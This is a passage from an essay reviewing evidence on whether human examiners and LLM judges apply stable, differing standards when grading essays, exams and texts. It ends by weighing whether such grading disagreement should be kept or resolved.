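|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Some | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

One question concerned the authority of a company director. According to the model answer, it turned on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which makes an exception for outsiders who act in good faith. Three of the five candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule in Section 1023. The scores for these answers were:

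| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Answer 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Everyone accepted that the conclusions were correct and that the citation was missing, but they disagreed about which band an answer with that omission belonged in. A rated the reasoning in the first answer "unusable", B and C rated it good, and the three language models rated it acceptable.

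Severity explains very little of this. A averaged 5.5 on the other 12 answers, about 0.7 points below the average of B and C, but was about 5.6 points below them on these three. The three answers also account for most of the examiners' disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 on all 15 answers and 0.73 without the contested three. These figures are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

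The study comes close to showing that examiner A holds a consistent standard. A was strict on three answers with the same flaw, which is some evidence of a pattern, and the importance of a decisive legal provision is plainly relevant to a bar examination. The examiners' scores and comments make the point of disagreement easy to check against the text. But no examiner marked the answers twice, and all three contested answers come from one question.

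An ambiguous rubric is another plausible explanation for the disagreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the split to the regulation, which does not specify how to grade a correct answer that omits a decisive citation. They held no calibration meeting because they wanted to observe such differences, so the study cannot show whether the examiners would still have disagreed under a clearer rule.

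The researchers then enlarged the panel to 29 raters by having 26 language models, including the three in the table, score the same answers. On the three contested answers, 22 models averaged 5 or more, in or near the range of B and C. Three models fell between that range and A. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.33, but it gave one of the answers 5.5, so no model consistently scored the answers as A did.

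Anyone who chooses an LLM judge by how well it agrees with a human panel will probably pick one that forgives the omission, as two of the three examiners did, and A's view will disappear from the results. The models' near-unanimity does not make A wrong, but one examiner is not enough to show that a substantial minority of Thai examiners share A's view.

### Personal theories of good performance

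Medical educators have tried to find the source of such differences by listening to assessors while they judge. Govaerts, Van de Wiel and colleagues (2012), in *Workplace-based assessment*, showed 34 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors two videos of medical students with patients. In the shorter video, about eczema, the student communicated badly. The longer one, about chest pain from heart disease, showed a more mixed performance. The supervisors thought aloud as they judged the students and filled in a rating form.

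Govaerts and colleagues concluded that each supervisor works from a personal performance theory, their own idea of what a good family doctor does. People form these theories through training, professional experience and contact with colleagues, and the theories can differ from the official criteria. The researchers used the recordings to compile 17 related dimensions of performance, including empathy, physical examination, shared decision-making and time management.

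The researchers measured how much supervisors differed by counting how many mentioned each dimension, such as empathy. Supervisors differ most on a dimension when half of them mention it, and not at all when all or none do. By this measure, the supervisors varied substantially. Those with many years of experience varied about as much as those with few, which suggests that the differences don't disappear with experience.

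The think-aloud method records graders' reasons as they judge, before they have had long to tidy them up, and most of the 17 dimensions are clearly relevant to medicine. But a supervisor who does not mention empathy may have noticed it and found nothing worth saying, and two videos are too few to show that each supervisor's theory carries over to other students. Most supervisors also began forming an impression of the student, including guesses about personality, as soon as the video started, which leaves room for prejudice.

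Researchers dispute how to interpret such findings. *Seeing the 'black box' differently* (Gingerich, Kogan and colleagues, 2014), a review by researchers with different perspectives, sets out three views of why assessors disagree.

One view is that assessors are trainable, and that they disagree because they do not know the criteria or do not apply them properly. Many compare trainees with themselves, for instance, which is a poor standard because practising doctors' own skills vary and are sometimes deficient. Others mistake their guesses about a trainee's knowledge or attitude for observations, or raise a mark to avoid an awkward conversation. On this view, assessors should be taught a shared set of criteria based on evidence about good care.

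Another view is that assessors are fallible because human memory and attention are limited. They fall back on stereotypes and comparisons, often without realising it. Gingerich and colleagues cite experiments by Yeates and colleagues in which assessors scored a middling performance lower after a good one and higher after a poor one. On this view, training will achieve little, and the assessment system has to compensate for the errors.

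The third view is that assessors are meaningfully idiosyncratic. Experts can draw on their experience to make sense of complicated situations, and two experts may reach different, legitimate interpretations of the same performance. The other two views treat every difference between assessors as error, while this one allows that more than one account of how well the trainee did may be true.

Gingerich and colleagues regard the three views as compatible and recommend using parts of each, which seems right, since each fits different sources of disagreement. Training can help when a rubric is ambiguous, but it is less likely to remove the effect of the previous candidate. If the physics assistants' dispute over burden of proof is a real difference of standards, training would replace one defensible standard with another.

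Scores alone rarely show whether graders disagree because of error or because they hold different standards. In *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* (Roduta Roberts, Cook and Chao, 2020), pairs of assessors marked 95 occupational therapy students in a simulated meeting with a supervisor. Differences between the students were the largest source of variance, followed by a term that combines random error with assessors' differing responses to particular students. The researchers also asked eight of the assessors to think aloud as they reviewed recordings, and concluded that the findings could be read either as a problem for training or as a sign of individual expertise.

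### Which qualities divide readers

Graders disagree more about some things than others. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, broke a total score into its parts to see where readers differ. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature used 16 criteria, worth 100 points in total, to score 30 argumentative essays, six written by students and 24 by language models.

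Park and Han measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when readers give nearly the same scores and close to 0 when their scores say little about one another:

| | One reader | Average of three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.605 | 0.821 |
| Creativity of content | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.091 | 0.231 |

The three readers broadly agreed on the total score but hardly agreed on creativity and natural phrasing, so a school that looked only at the total would miss their disagreement. These two criteria were among the few on which the students' essays had the highest average. Much of the models' 18-point lead in the total came from formal correctness. For example, every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling and related conventions.

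The readers' low agreement on creativity and phrasing does not show that they held different standards. The disagreement is relevant, since both criteria are in the rubric. But the readers did not record reasons for individual scores or mark the essays again, and these criteria used coarse scales on which a small hesitation can change a score by several points. The readers also guessed whether each essay came from a student or a model while they were scoring it. A reader who believes that models cannot be creative might have marked an essay on its supposed author instead of its text.

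Graders might also have agreed less on the total score in an ordinary class. An intraclass correlation rises when the works differ widely in quality, and the model essays in this study had much higher totals than the student essays.

### Do standards last, and can experts state them?

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence on whether experts repeat their scores. Specialists in language technology and information technology scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. About three months later, experts scored a set of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one point.

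This result weakens the case for treating a single score as a sign of a lasting standard. It may be imprecise, since all three percentages are multiples of one-eighth and could come from a very small sample. Drift of this size also matters more when the experts' scores were close to begin with. A one-point change could erase a one-point gap between two experts, but it would leave most of a four-point gap.

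Lin and colleagues also tested whether experts can state the standards they use. All nine experts filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasons for scoring some example proposals. The researchers then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert, and counted how often it gave exactly the same score as that expert. One version of the model used only the expert's background and some scored examples, while another also used the expert's stated criteria.

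Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate than the background-only version for seven of the nine experts. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 18.3%. Adding the experts' reasoning about examples also left accuracy below the background-only version for seven experts.

Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is tacit, relying on knowledge that experts cannot fully put into words. They also note that the experts filled in the questionnaire after the original scoring, so some answers may be rationalisations. The model is another possible cause. The researchers inserted the information with a technique designed mainly for correcting facts in a model's memory, and a stronger model that could read and apply the criteria might have done better.

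Lin and colleagues conclude that experts "can apply different but still reasonable standards". Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that experts' scores are hard to predict. Before any adjustment, the model's accuracy ranged from 2% for one expert to 34% for another, but only exact matches counted, so a difference in how harshly the experts graded could produce much of that range. The experts gave reasons that concerned relevant qualities, but it is uncertain whether those reasons produced the scores.

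## Evidence that AI graders apply different standards of quality

AI graders are easier than people to test for stable standards. A model can mark the same essay fifty times without tiring or remembering its earlier marks, and then mark thousands of others. Several studies from 2026 compared language models this way and found stable differences between them, but some of these are only differences in severity and others involve clear mistakes. Models also sometimes agree for poor reasons.

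### Nine judges with recognisable scores

In *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), nine LLM judges scored 120 video-based items three times each (3,240 evaluations). Krippendorff's alpha between the judges was 0.042, barely above the 0 expected from unrelated scores, and it was negative on two dimensions. Yet each judge was consistent across its three runs.

Nasser then trained a classifier to identify which judge produced an evaluation. Using only the rubric scores, it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine judges. Adding information about each judge's behavior raised its accuracy to 89.9%. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2, two models from the same company, with 99.6% accuracy.

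Nasser concludes that each judge has its own "implicit theory of quality" and that averaging the judges' scores produces a verdict that matches none of them. Nasser calls these theories evaluative dispositions. They include how harsh a judge is, which dimensions it emphasises, how stable its scores are and how well it supports them with evidence.

The repeated runs are good evidence of recurrence. The trouble is that harshness, or severity, could produce both of the main results by itself. Suppose that two judges mark three essays:

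| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge B | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The judges agree completely about which essays are better and by how much. But alpha is exactly 0 if it uses squared differences, as is usual for numerical marks. Someone who knew the judges' habits could identify the judge from a single mark about 83% of the time, since only a mark of 3 is ambiguous. If B were three points more generous than A instead of two, alpha would be −0.29 and that person could always identify the judge.

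Differences in scale use have a similar effect. A judge that gives almost everything a 3 or a 4 is easy to distinguish from one that uses the whole scale, even if they rank the works identically. Agreement coefficients also fall when marks bunch together. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.466 on six questions that had no published rubric, compared with 0.94 or more on the other questions. The judges gave nearly every answer to those six questions a similar mark, so the correlation was low even though their marks for the same answer were not unusually far apart.

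A fairer test of Nasser's claim would adjust every judge's scores to the same average and spread on each dimension before training the classifier. If the classifier could still identify the judges, differences in severity and scale use could not fully explain how it did so.

### How much is severity?

Other studies suggest that the share of disagreement due to severity varies widely. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), pairs of LLM judges scored answers that another model produced during training. The researchers set aside the 25.35% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.61% of these higher than the other judge, a DeepSeek model, did. The rubrics were explicit, but the DeepSeek model applied them more strictly. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), models evaluated assessments of business risk, and their average biases ranged from −0.33 to +0.77 points.

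In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, differences in severity mattered only slightly more than differing responses to particular essays. Severity mattered much less in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), in which three leading models marked writing tasks. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.72, a measure that ignores differences in severity, and an intraclass correlation of 0.67, a measure that such differences lower. The two figures use slightly different sets of scores, but the small gap between them suggests that most of the disagreement was about the works themselves.

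Correcting severity can also leave serious disagreement about which work is better. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave models some marked examples before having them grade physics essays. The models' average mark moved close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays remained almost unrelated to the human ranking.

Near-zero agreement is not typical of LLM judges, however. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding systems, three leading models made 1,306 judgements about whether responses met narrow, self-contained criteria. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.84.

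### Shared perceptions, different priorities

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has judges choose the better of two texts. A judge that marks everything low still has to choose one, so its severity cannot affect the result.

Each judgement can be divided into perception and prioritization. Perception is how a judge compares the texts on separate attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Prioritization is how much each attribute counts towards the overall choice. Two judges might therefore disagree because they rate the texts differently on an attribute or because they give the attributes different weights.

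Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses to the same request from 17 public datasets. Most of the responses are chatbot answers, and none of the datasets consists of student essays. Twenty-one language models chose an overall winner for each pair and also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, one at a time. The models answered every attribute question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and the researchers counted an answer only if the model picked the same response both times.

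The main analysis leaves out two small models that usually picked whichever response came second. Pairs of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus".

In one case, the judges compared two answers to a request for a home workout. Eight preferred answer A and 11 preferred answer B. All 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated A more insightful. Their overall disagreement could therefore come from differences in how heavily they weighted each quality.

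To estimate these priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each judge's choices:

Pr(judge j chooses A) ≈ σ(bⱼ + wⱼ · dⱼ)

Here dⱼ lists the judge's attribute comparisons, with +1 where A has more of an attribute, −1 where B has more and 0 where the judge gave no consistent answer. The list wⱼ contains a weight for each attribute, and bⱼ is the judge's general leaning towards A or B. The model multiplies each comparison by its weight, adds up the results and uses σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to turn the total into a probability.

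Suppose a judge weights insight at 1.5 and specificity at 0.5, and has no general leaning. For the workout answers, the total is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the judge has a 73% chance of choosing A. A judge with the opposite weights has a total of −1 and a 27% chance of choosing A, even though both judges perceive the answers identically.

Each judge's fitted weights were stable, but they differed from other judges' weights. When the researchers estimated the weights separately from two halves of the data, the reliability of each judge's weights was between 0.911 and 0.986. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609, but it would have been about 0.94 if all the judges had shared the same priorities and differed only through estimation error. The weights still differed, with a correlation of 0.575, when the researchers replaced each judge's own attribute comparisons with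 the majority's.

Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, while Gemma-3-27B, an older model from the same family, weighted empathy more heavily than correctness. Judges also differed much more than expected by chance in how they weighted strategy, relevance and correctness, all qualities a grader could reasonably consider.

This is the best evidence so far that AI graders differ in pattern as well as severity, because the weights predict choices on pairs that the researchers did not use to estimate them. It is weaker evidence about the judges' reasons, because the researchers inferred the weights from the judges' choices and did not ask the judges to explain those choices. The weights are also less dependable for a single kind of task. When Cao and colleagues estimated them separately for each dataset, a similar measure of reproducibility ranged from 0.19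 to 0.78.

### The limits of the hidden consensus

Seven people also judged 23 of the pairs, including 21 on which the models had disagreed. The table compares their agreement with that of the models:

| Judges and pairs | Agreement on the winner | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 models, 11,524 pairs that divided them | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| 7 people, 21 selected pairs | 57.6% | 92.8% |
| 19 models, consistent attribute answers only | 77.1% | 90.7% |
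| 19 models, first answer to each attribute question | 76.7% | 76.5% |

The human results resemble the models', but the demonstration was small. The researchers chose pairs whose differences were easy to inspect and asked about only two or three attributes for each. People also chose a winner before they compared the attributes, which may have influenced those comparisons.

The last row of the table is more damaging because it shows that the judges agreed no more about attributes than about winners when Cao and colleagues used only the first answer to each attribute question. The consensus on attributes therefore applies only to comparisons where both judges answered consistently, about 22% of those where they chose different winners. The judges chose each overall winner only once, so noise in those choices could not be filtered out in the same way.

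The average also hides large differences between attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more long-winded 96% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Agreement was similarly low on whether the final answer was correct (66.0%) and on the quality of the strategy (68.4%), compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

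Questions of fact often have a right answer, so when graders disagree about factual accuracy, one of them may have made a mistake. If one of two AI assessments of a history essay accepts a false date, the teacher should not assume that the assessments reflect different priorities.

Cao and colleagues also swapped parts of their fitted models between judges. Using another judge's attribute comparisons reduced prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%, while using another judge's weights reduced it only to 79.9%. The two swaps are not equal in size, so the figures do not show which part causes more disagreement, but they are a reason not to attribute all of it to differences in priorities.

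### Changing a judge's priorities

People can change judges' priorities if those priorities can be written as weights. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute comparisons but replaced its weights with new ones learned separately for each dataset. They learned the weights from three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest, using reference labels that recorded which response was preferred by people, other AI systems or the makers of a benchmark.

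This reweighting raised the average agreement with the reference labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset that had unusually obvious differences of style, the improvement was 3.99 percentage points instead of 5.49.

For four of the models, the researchers compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself. Reweighting gave better results on all four with 256 labelled pairs from each dataset, but fine-tuning was better on three with all the available labels. They also tried a rubric that named the six most important attributes but left the judge to decide how much each one counted. Reweighting with the same six attributes was clearly better than the rubric on three models and practically equal on the fourth.

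The right weights depended heavily on whose preferences the labels recorded. Choosing the more verbose response matched the labels 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another. Somebody therefore has to choose a standard before reweighting can move a judge towards it.

### One judge repeated, or two judges compared

Unlike *JudgeProfile*, *The Coin Flip Judge?* collected its judges' overall choices repeatedly. Its two small OpenAI models compared each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority verdict. This figure averaged 2.9% on 14 of the pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. A model's majority verdict took an average of 11 trials to reach a 95% chance of matching its majority verdict from all 50.

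The two models' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions (76%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Each majority came from 50 trials, so chance explains little of the disagreement, except on questions where a model was almost evenly split. The models therefore seem to differ in some consistent ways. Three of the seven mismatches were mild, with a tie from one model and a winner from the other.

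However, the wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. In a test on ten of the questions, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (25%), compared with 24% when one model replaced the other. These samples are small, but they suggest that researchers should attribute a stable standard to a model together with its instructions, not to the model alone.

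### A theory of good writing, stated and tested

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for a standard there too. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had one such model, DeepSeek R1, judge 30 texts ranging from novels by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts. The model consistently favoured deliberate artistic choices over mere correctness, and its reasoning focused on craft, depth and a distinctive voice, often with praise for precise vocabulary. It gave clear, accurate news writing about 6 out of 10 and literary prose 9 or 10.

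Moëll then tested whether the scores followed this stated theory. He took five well-known literary passages and weakened them in different ways, for example by changing "spiteful" to "mean" in the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. DeepSeek R1 scored every version in five separate runs, and a second model, Qwen QwQ, scored them once:

| Change to the passage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, Qwen QwQ |
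|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All changes together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Structure and voice strongly affected both models' scores, but vocabulary barely did. DeepSeek's reasoning therefore overstated the effect of vocabulary on its scores, which is a reason to check a model's explanation before accepting it.

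The study supports the claim that models have stable standards more strongly than the claim that their standards differ. The two models ranked the original 30 texts similarly (correlation 0.805). Qwen deducted nearly twice as many points as the other model for a generic voice, but that figure comes from one run and only four passages.

Reputation may also have biased the scores in favour of well-known authors. DeepSeek named the author or work in its reasoning about six of the 30 texts, all by famous writers. It moved two of these, essays by George Orwell and Joan Didion, from journalism into the literary category.

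### Agreement for poor reasons

Models can also share a standard that experts reject. In the study by Song and colleagues, three judges ranked 32 language models by overall writing quality almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but agreed less about individual pieces of writing. The researchers argue that much of this agreement came from surface features, such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone.

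One piece was a pitch to investors for a company that would sell private tutoring to Chinese schoolchildren. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, with praise for its professional tone and clear projections. All three judges missed that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021.

Song and colleagues then had the judges write down relevant knowledge and their own likely biases before making a rubric and scoring the work. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.643 to 0.426 for writing by one of the two models the researchers examined most closely, and from 0.667 to 0.529 for writing by the other.

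The researchers think this reveals hidden disagreement. That may be right for some works, but the pitch is a poor example of differing standards. Claude noticed that the pitch's financial figures contradicted each other, which anyone can check, so a judge that gives such a pitch nearly full marks has probably made a mistake.

Song and colleagues also varied how much of the rubric the judges shared. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlations averaged 0.224 and 0.254 for the two models' writing. When the judges used the same five headings, such as content and style, but still wrote their own criteria, the correlations rose to 0.543 and 0.702. They describe the independent rubrics as different but valid ways to evaluate the work. To show that these standards last, a researcher would also have to check that each judge writes a similar rubric the next time.

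The study had no human scores for comparison. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides human judgments of scientific literature reviews. In it, 105 researchers who had written AI papers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew. They ranked human-written drafts first on all five qualities. When an AI draft competed with a human draft and there was a clear winner on overall usefulness, the AI draft won 23% of the time.

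An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, reached almost the opposite conclusion and ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten sources for overall usefulness. Zhao and colleagues then compared its verdicts with those of a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Quality | Two experts agreed | Two LLM judges agreed | LLM judge matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83.3% | 78.3% | 58.6% |
| Support for claims | 55.6% | 74.7% | 55.4% |
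| Structure | 63.9% | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| Research suggestions | 55.6% | 73.9% | 62.0% |
| Overall usefulness | 86.1% | 74.7% | 60.6% |

(The last column gives half credit whenever the expert had no preference, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.)

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models shared a preference for polished text over real synthesis. The evidence is strongest on overall usefulness, where the experts largely agreed and the models' judgments differed from theirs. On support for claims and research suggestions, the experts often disagreed among themselves, so it is less clear that the models were wrong. The expert agreement figures are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests they may come from only a few dozen comparisons.

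Studies of student essays also suggest that AI graders apply different standards from human graders. The University of Cambridge reports that in a project using 761 psychology essays from three British universities, AI models' marks were much closer to each other than to human markers' marks. Another summary from the university lists oversensitivity to essay length and range of vocabulary among the faults of AI marking. The point about vocabulary contrasts with Moëll's finding, perhaps because simplifying a few words in a famous passage changes it much less than one student's essay differs from another's.

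*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that on some rubrics, including one for essays by English learners, every LLM judge differed from the human raters in the same direction. Perhaps the models read the criteria literally, while the raters knew what to expect from learners. The models may also have picked up shared habits in training, or be reluctant to award top marks.

A panel of AI judges can therefore disagree less than a group of human experts would. In the Thai bar examination study, for example, most models did not penalize an omission that one examiner did. Adding more models will not necessarily reveal the missing view.

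### Opinions about the topic, and plain mistakes

Some stable differences in scoring come from prejudice. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested models on 27,756 persuasive arguments that took different sides on the same topics. The models gave higher ratings to claims that matched positions they had acquired in training, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A bare assertion for the side a model favoured could score higher than a well-made argument for the other side. Inflated ratings of this kind made up 88% of the failures the researchers analysed, and the same problem occurred when models judged essays and debates.

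A persuasive essay's mark should not depend on whether the grader agrees with it. A model biased against school uniforms might describe every essay in favour of them as poorly argued, and a teacher who read only one of those rationales would have no reason to suspect bias.

Other disagreements are errors. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, compared a language model's marks with the average marks of a large group of teachers. Its *Can you find the AI howler?* describes cases in which the model preferred a piece of writing that the teachers, and everyone who later reviewed the examples, thought was clearly worse. The company calls these "Maradona errors", after a footballer's obvious handball that the referee missed. It acknowledges that markers can conceive of quality differently, but argues that some decisions are wrong. Its *What is Comparative Judgement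 and why does it work?* adds that such errors occurred even when overall agreement was good.

No More Marking then switched from having the model mark each piece to having it choose between two pieces at a time. A statistical procedure combines thousands of these choices into a scale. In four large assessments, the AI agreed with 80 to 85% of human choices. The company and the schools reviewed the largest disagreements, about one in a thousand judgements, and the company concluded that the human judge was wrong in every case. In a later update, the company had still found no major error in the AI's judging, although mistakes in transcribing handwriting sometimes led to a wrong result.

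No More Marking sells this service, so its judgment of the disagreements needs independent confirmation. Reviewing only disagreements would also miss any errors the AI and the human judges shared. But if the baffling choices disappeared when the method changed, the marking procedure probably caused them, rather than a considered view about writing.

### Is "belief" the right word?

The case for showing several assessments starts from the idea that graders disagree because they have different beliefs about good work. A teacher who believes evidence matters more than style will usually mark that way, explain the view when asked, and defend or revise it when a colleague objects. Rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning should make little difference to the teacher's marks.

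The fitted weights of LLM judges are stable and predict their choices. It is less certain that the judges explain those choices accurately or reach consistent verdicts. DeepSeek's explanations overstated the importance of vocabulary, and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* a harmless change of wording reversed a quarter of the verdicts tested. Cao and colleagues also warn that their weights describe how a judge behaves, not how it computes its answer.

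An AI judge may not follow its own criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called schematic adherence: how much of a judge's overall verdict its scores on the rubric's criteria explain. If a model scores an essay highly on every criterion but gives it a poor overall mark, something outside the rubric is affecting the result.

Some philosophers understand beliefs as dispositions to act and judge in certain ways, and might count a stable weighting as a thin kind of belief. Others think belief requires understanding or conscious thought. "Stable weighting" is a safer description of the evidence than "belief" or Nasser's "theory of quality" because it does not assume either view.

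Showing several assessments can be useful even if AI graders don't believe anything. A printed rubric has no beliefs, but if it gives 60% of the marks for evidence, it sets a standard that a teacher can understand and reject. An AI grader's weighting can be useful in the same way if it is stable, applies to qualities that should count towards the mark, and matches the explanation the teacher reads.

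The difference between a belief and a weighting does matter when people treat disagreement as evidence that more than one view is reasonable. If two experienced teachers disagree about an essay after reading it carefully, their training and experience give some reason to take both views seriously. But two models may have different weightings only because of training choices unrelated to marking. Before a school presents such a weighting to students as a legitimate standard, competent people should be willing to defend it. Reweighting is one way to start from such people's judgements, by fitting one set of weights to teachers who value evidence most and another to teachers who care more about persuasion.

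## Should disagreement be kept or resolved? The argument and its objections

Knowing that graders hold different standards does not tell a school what to do about it. The school could show students several standards, or it could choose one and train every grader, human or AI, to apply it. The argument for showing several has four premises:

1. Some disagreement between competent graders remains after they mark the work again and share their information.
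2. The remaining disagreement comes from standards that belong to the construct.
3. Nothing available settles which of these standards is right.
4. A consensus score hides information that its users need.

The conclusion is that an evaluator should show the differing justifications. Each premise may hold for one pair of marks and fail for another, so even a successful argument would not justify keeping every disagreement. The conclusion also depends on people being able to make good use of several justifications, which only experience can show.

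### Perspectivism

Much of the argument comes from language technology, where researchers usually merge several people's labels for a text into one correct answer. Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep the differing labels as data.

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is an early statement of this view. In its experiments, online workers read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors use in scans, to a disease. Some people chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both are reasonable readings. Everyone agreed about a sentence that plainly described antibiotics as a treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is a signal that a sentence is vague or ambiguous. They also found that more precise guidelines eliminated disagreement without improving the labels, since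 the guidelines forced people to choose answers they might not believe. A school that tightens its rubric until all its graders agree could have the same problem.

Aroyo and Welty do not keep every dissenting label, however. They classify a worker as low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and agrees with no other worker. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it would also catch a grader with a rare and well-founded standard. Their theory gives little reason to keep that grader's labels, because it holds that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely tied to consensus. The argument for showing several justifications does not depend on this theory, only on the claim that nobody can currently show which standard is right.

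Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority votes can contradict each other. If different people label two posts that contain the same phrase, one majority may find it hateful and the other may not. They therefore trained a language model to predict each person's label separately, using a shared representation of the text and a separate output layer for each person. The data were 27,665 social-media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, and Reddit posts that 82 people had labelled for six emotions. The model predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels alone. The spread of its predictions was also a better guide to where people disagreed than the usual uncertainty estimates.

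But this model ends by taking a vote among its predicted labels, and the researchers judge it by how well the result matches the human majority. It is therefore possible to keep individual judgements and still issue a single result. An institution can store each grader's mark and reasons, and merge the marks only when it has to make a decision.

Perspectivists also have a moral reason for keeping minority labels. *The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting silences minority views on questions such as whether a comment is toxic. The comparison with grading is imperfect, because people from a group that a post attacks may understand the attack better than others do, while being outnumbered gives a grader no special insight.

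### Would the disagreement survive a discussion?

Graders who disagree at first often agree after they confer. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three language models graded oral exams out of 20. Gemini's initial marks averaged 16.3, GPT-5's 13.7 and Claude's 13.0. After the models deliberated, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the overall mark in one group of students and 0.95 in another. In the first group, the gap between Gemini's and Claude's averages shrank from 3.3 points to about 1.1. If discussion removes most of the disagreement, showing students the initial marks would only burden them with judgments the graders hadn't finished making.

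Human experts can converge too. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, describe a study by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts checked disputed labels, such as whether a text was factually consistent. After the experts discussed the cases where they differed, their agreement rose from 0.486 to 0.851 on a version of kappa.

Neither result is much evidence about standards. The 3.3-point gap between the models was a difference in average marks, so that result mostly shows that deliberation can reduce differences in severity. Nahum's experts were trying to reach a consensus on whether texts were factually consistent, a question that usually has a right answer.

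People and models may also change their marks to match the majority without being persuaded. Gemini's marks changed the most, which *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments* takes as a sign of substantive revision. But Claude and GPT-5 already gave similar marks, so Gemini's would have changed in the same way if it had simply conformed.

A better test would let graders read each other's reasons and then mark again in private, with no instruction to agree. Any remaining difference would satisfy the premise. Indirect evidence suggests some would remain. For example, the physics teaching assistants who disagreed about an unexplained solution had the same information but differed over who bore the burden of proof. For most essay grading, the premise is plausible but has not been tested in this way.

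### Are the standards relevant?

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, explain when disagreement is worth preserving. They warn against "perspectival homogenization", which occurs when part of an AI system's development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. They limit this concern to relevant disagreement and deny that every minority position deserves to be kept.

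They give four reasons why disagreement can improve knowledge:

- People with different backgrounds bring different information and methods to a problem.
- People who have worked together to understand and resist their own group's oppression may notice things that others miss. Belonging to the group is not enough.
- People who expect to be challenged look harder for evidence and give better reasons.
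- The existence of disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason to be less confident.

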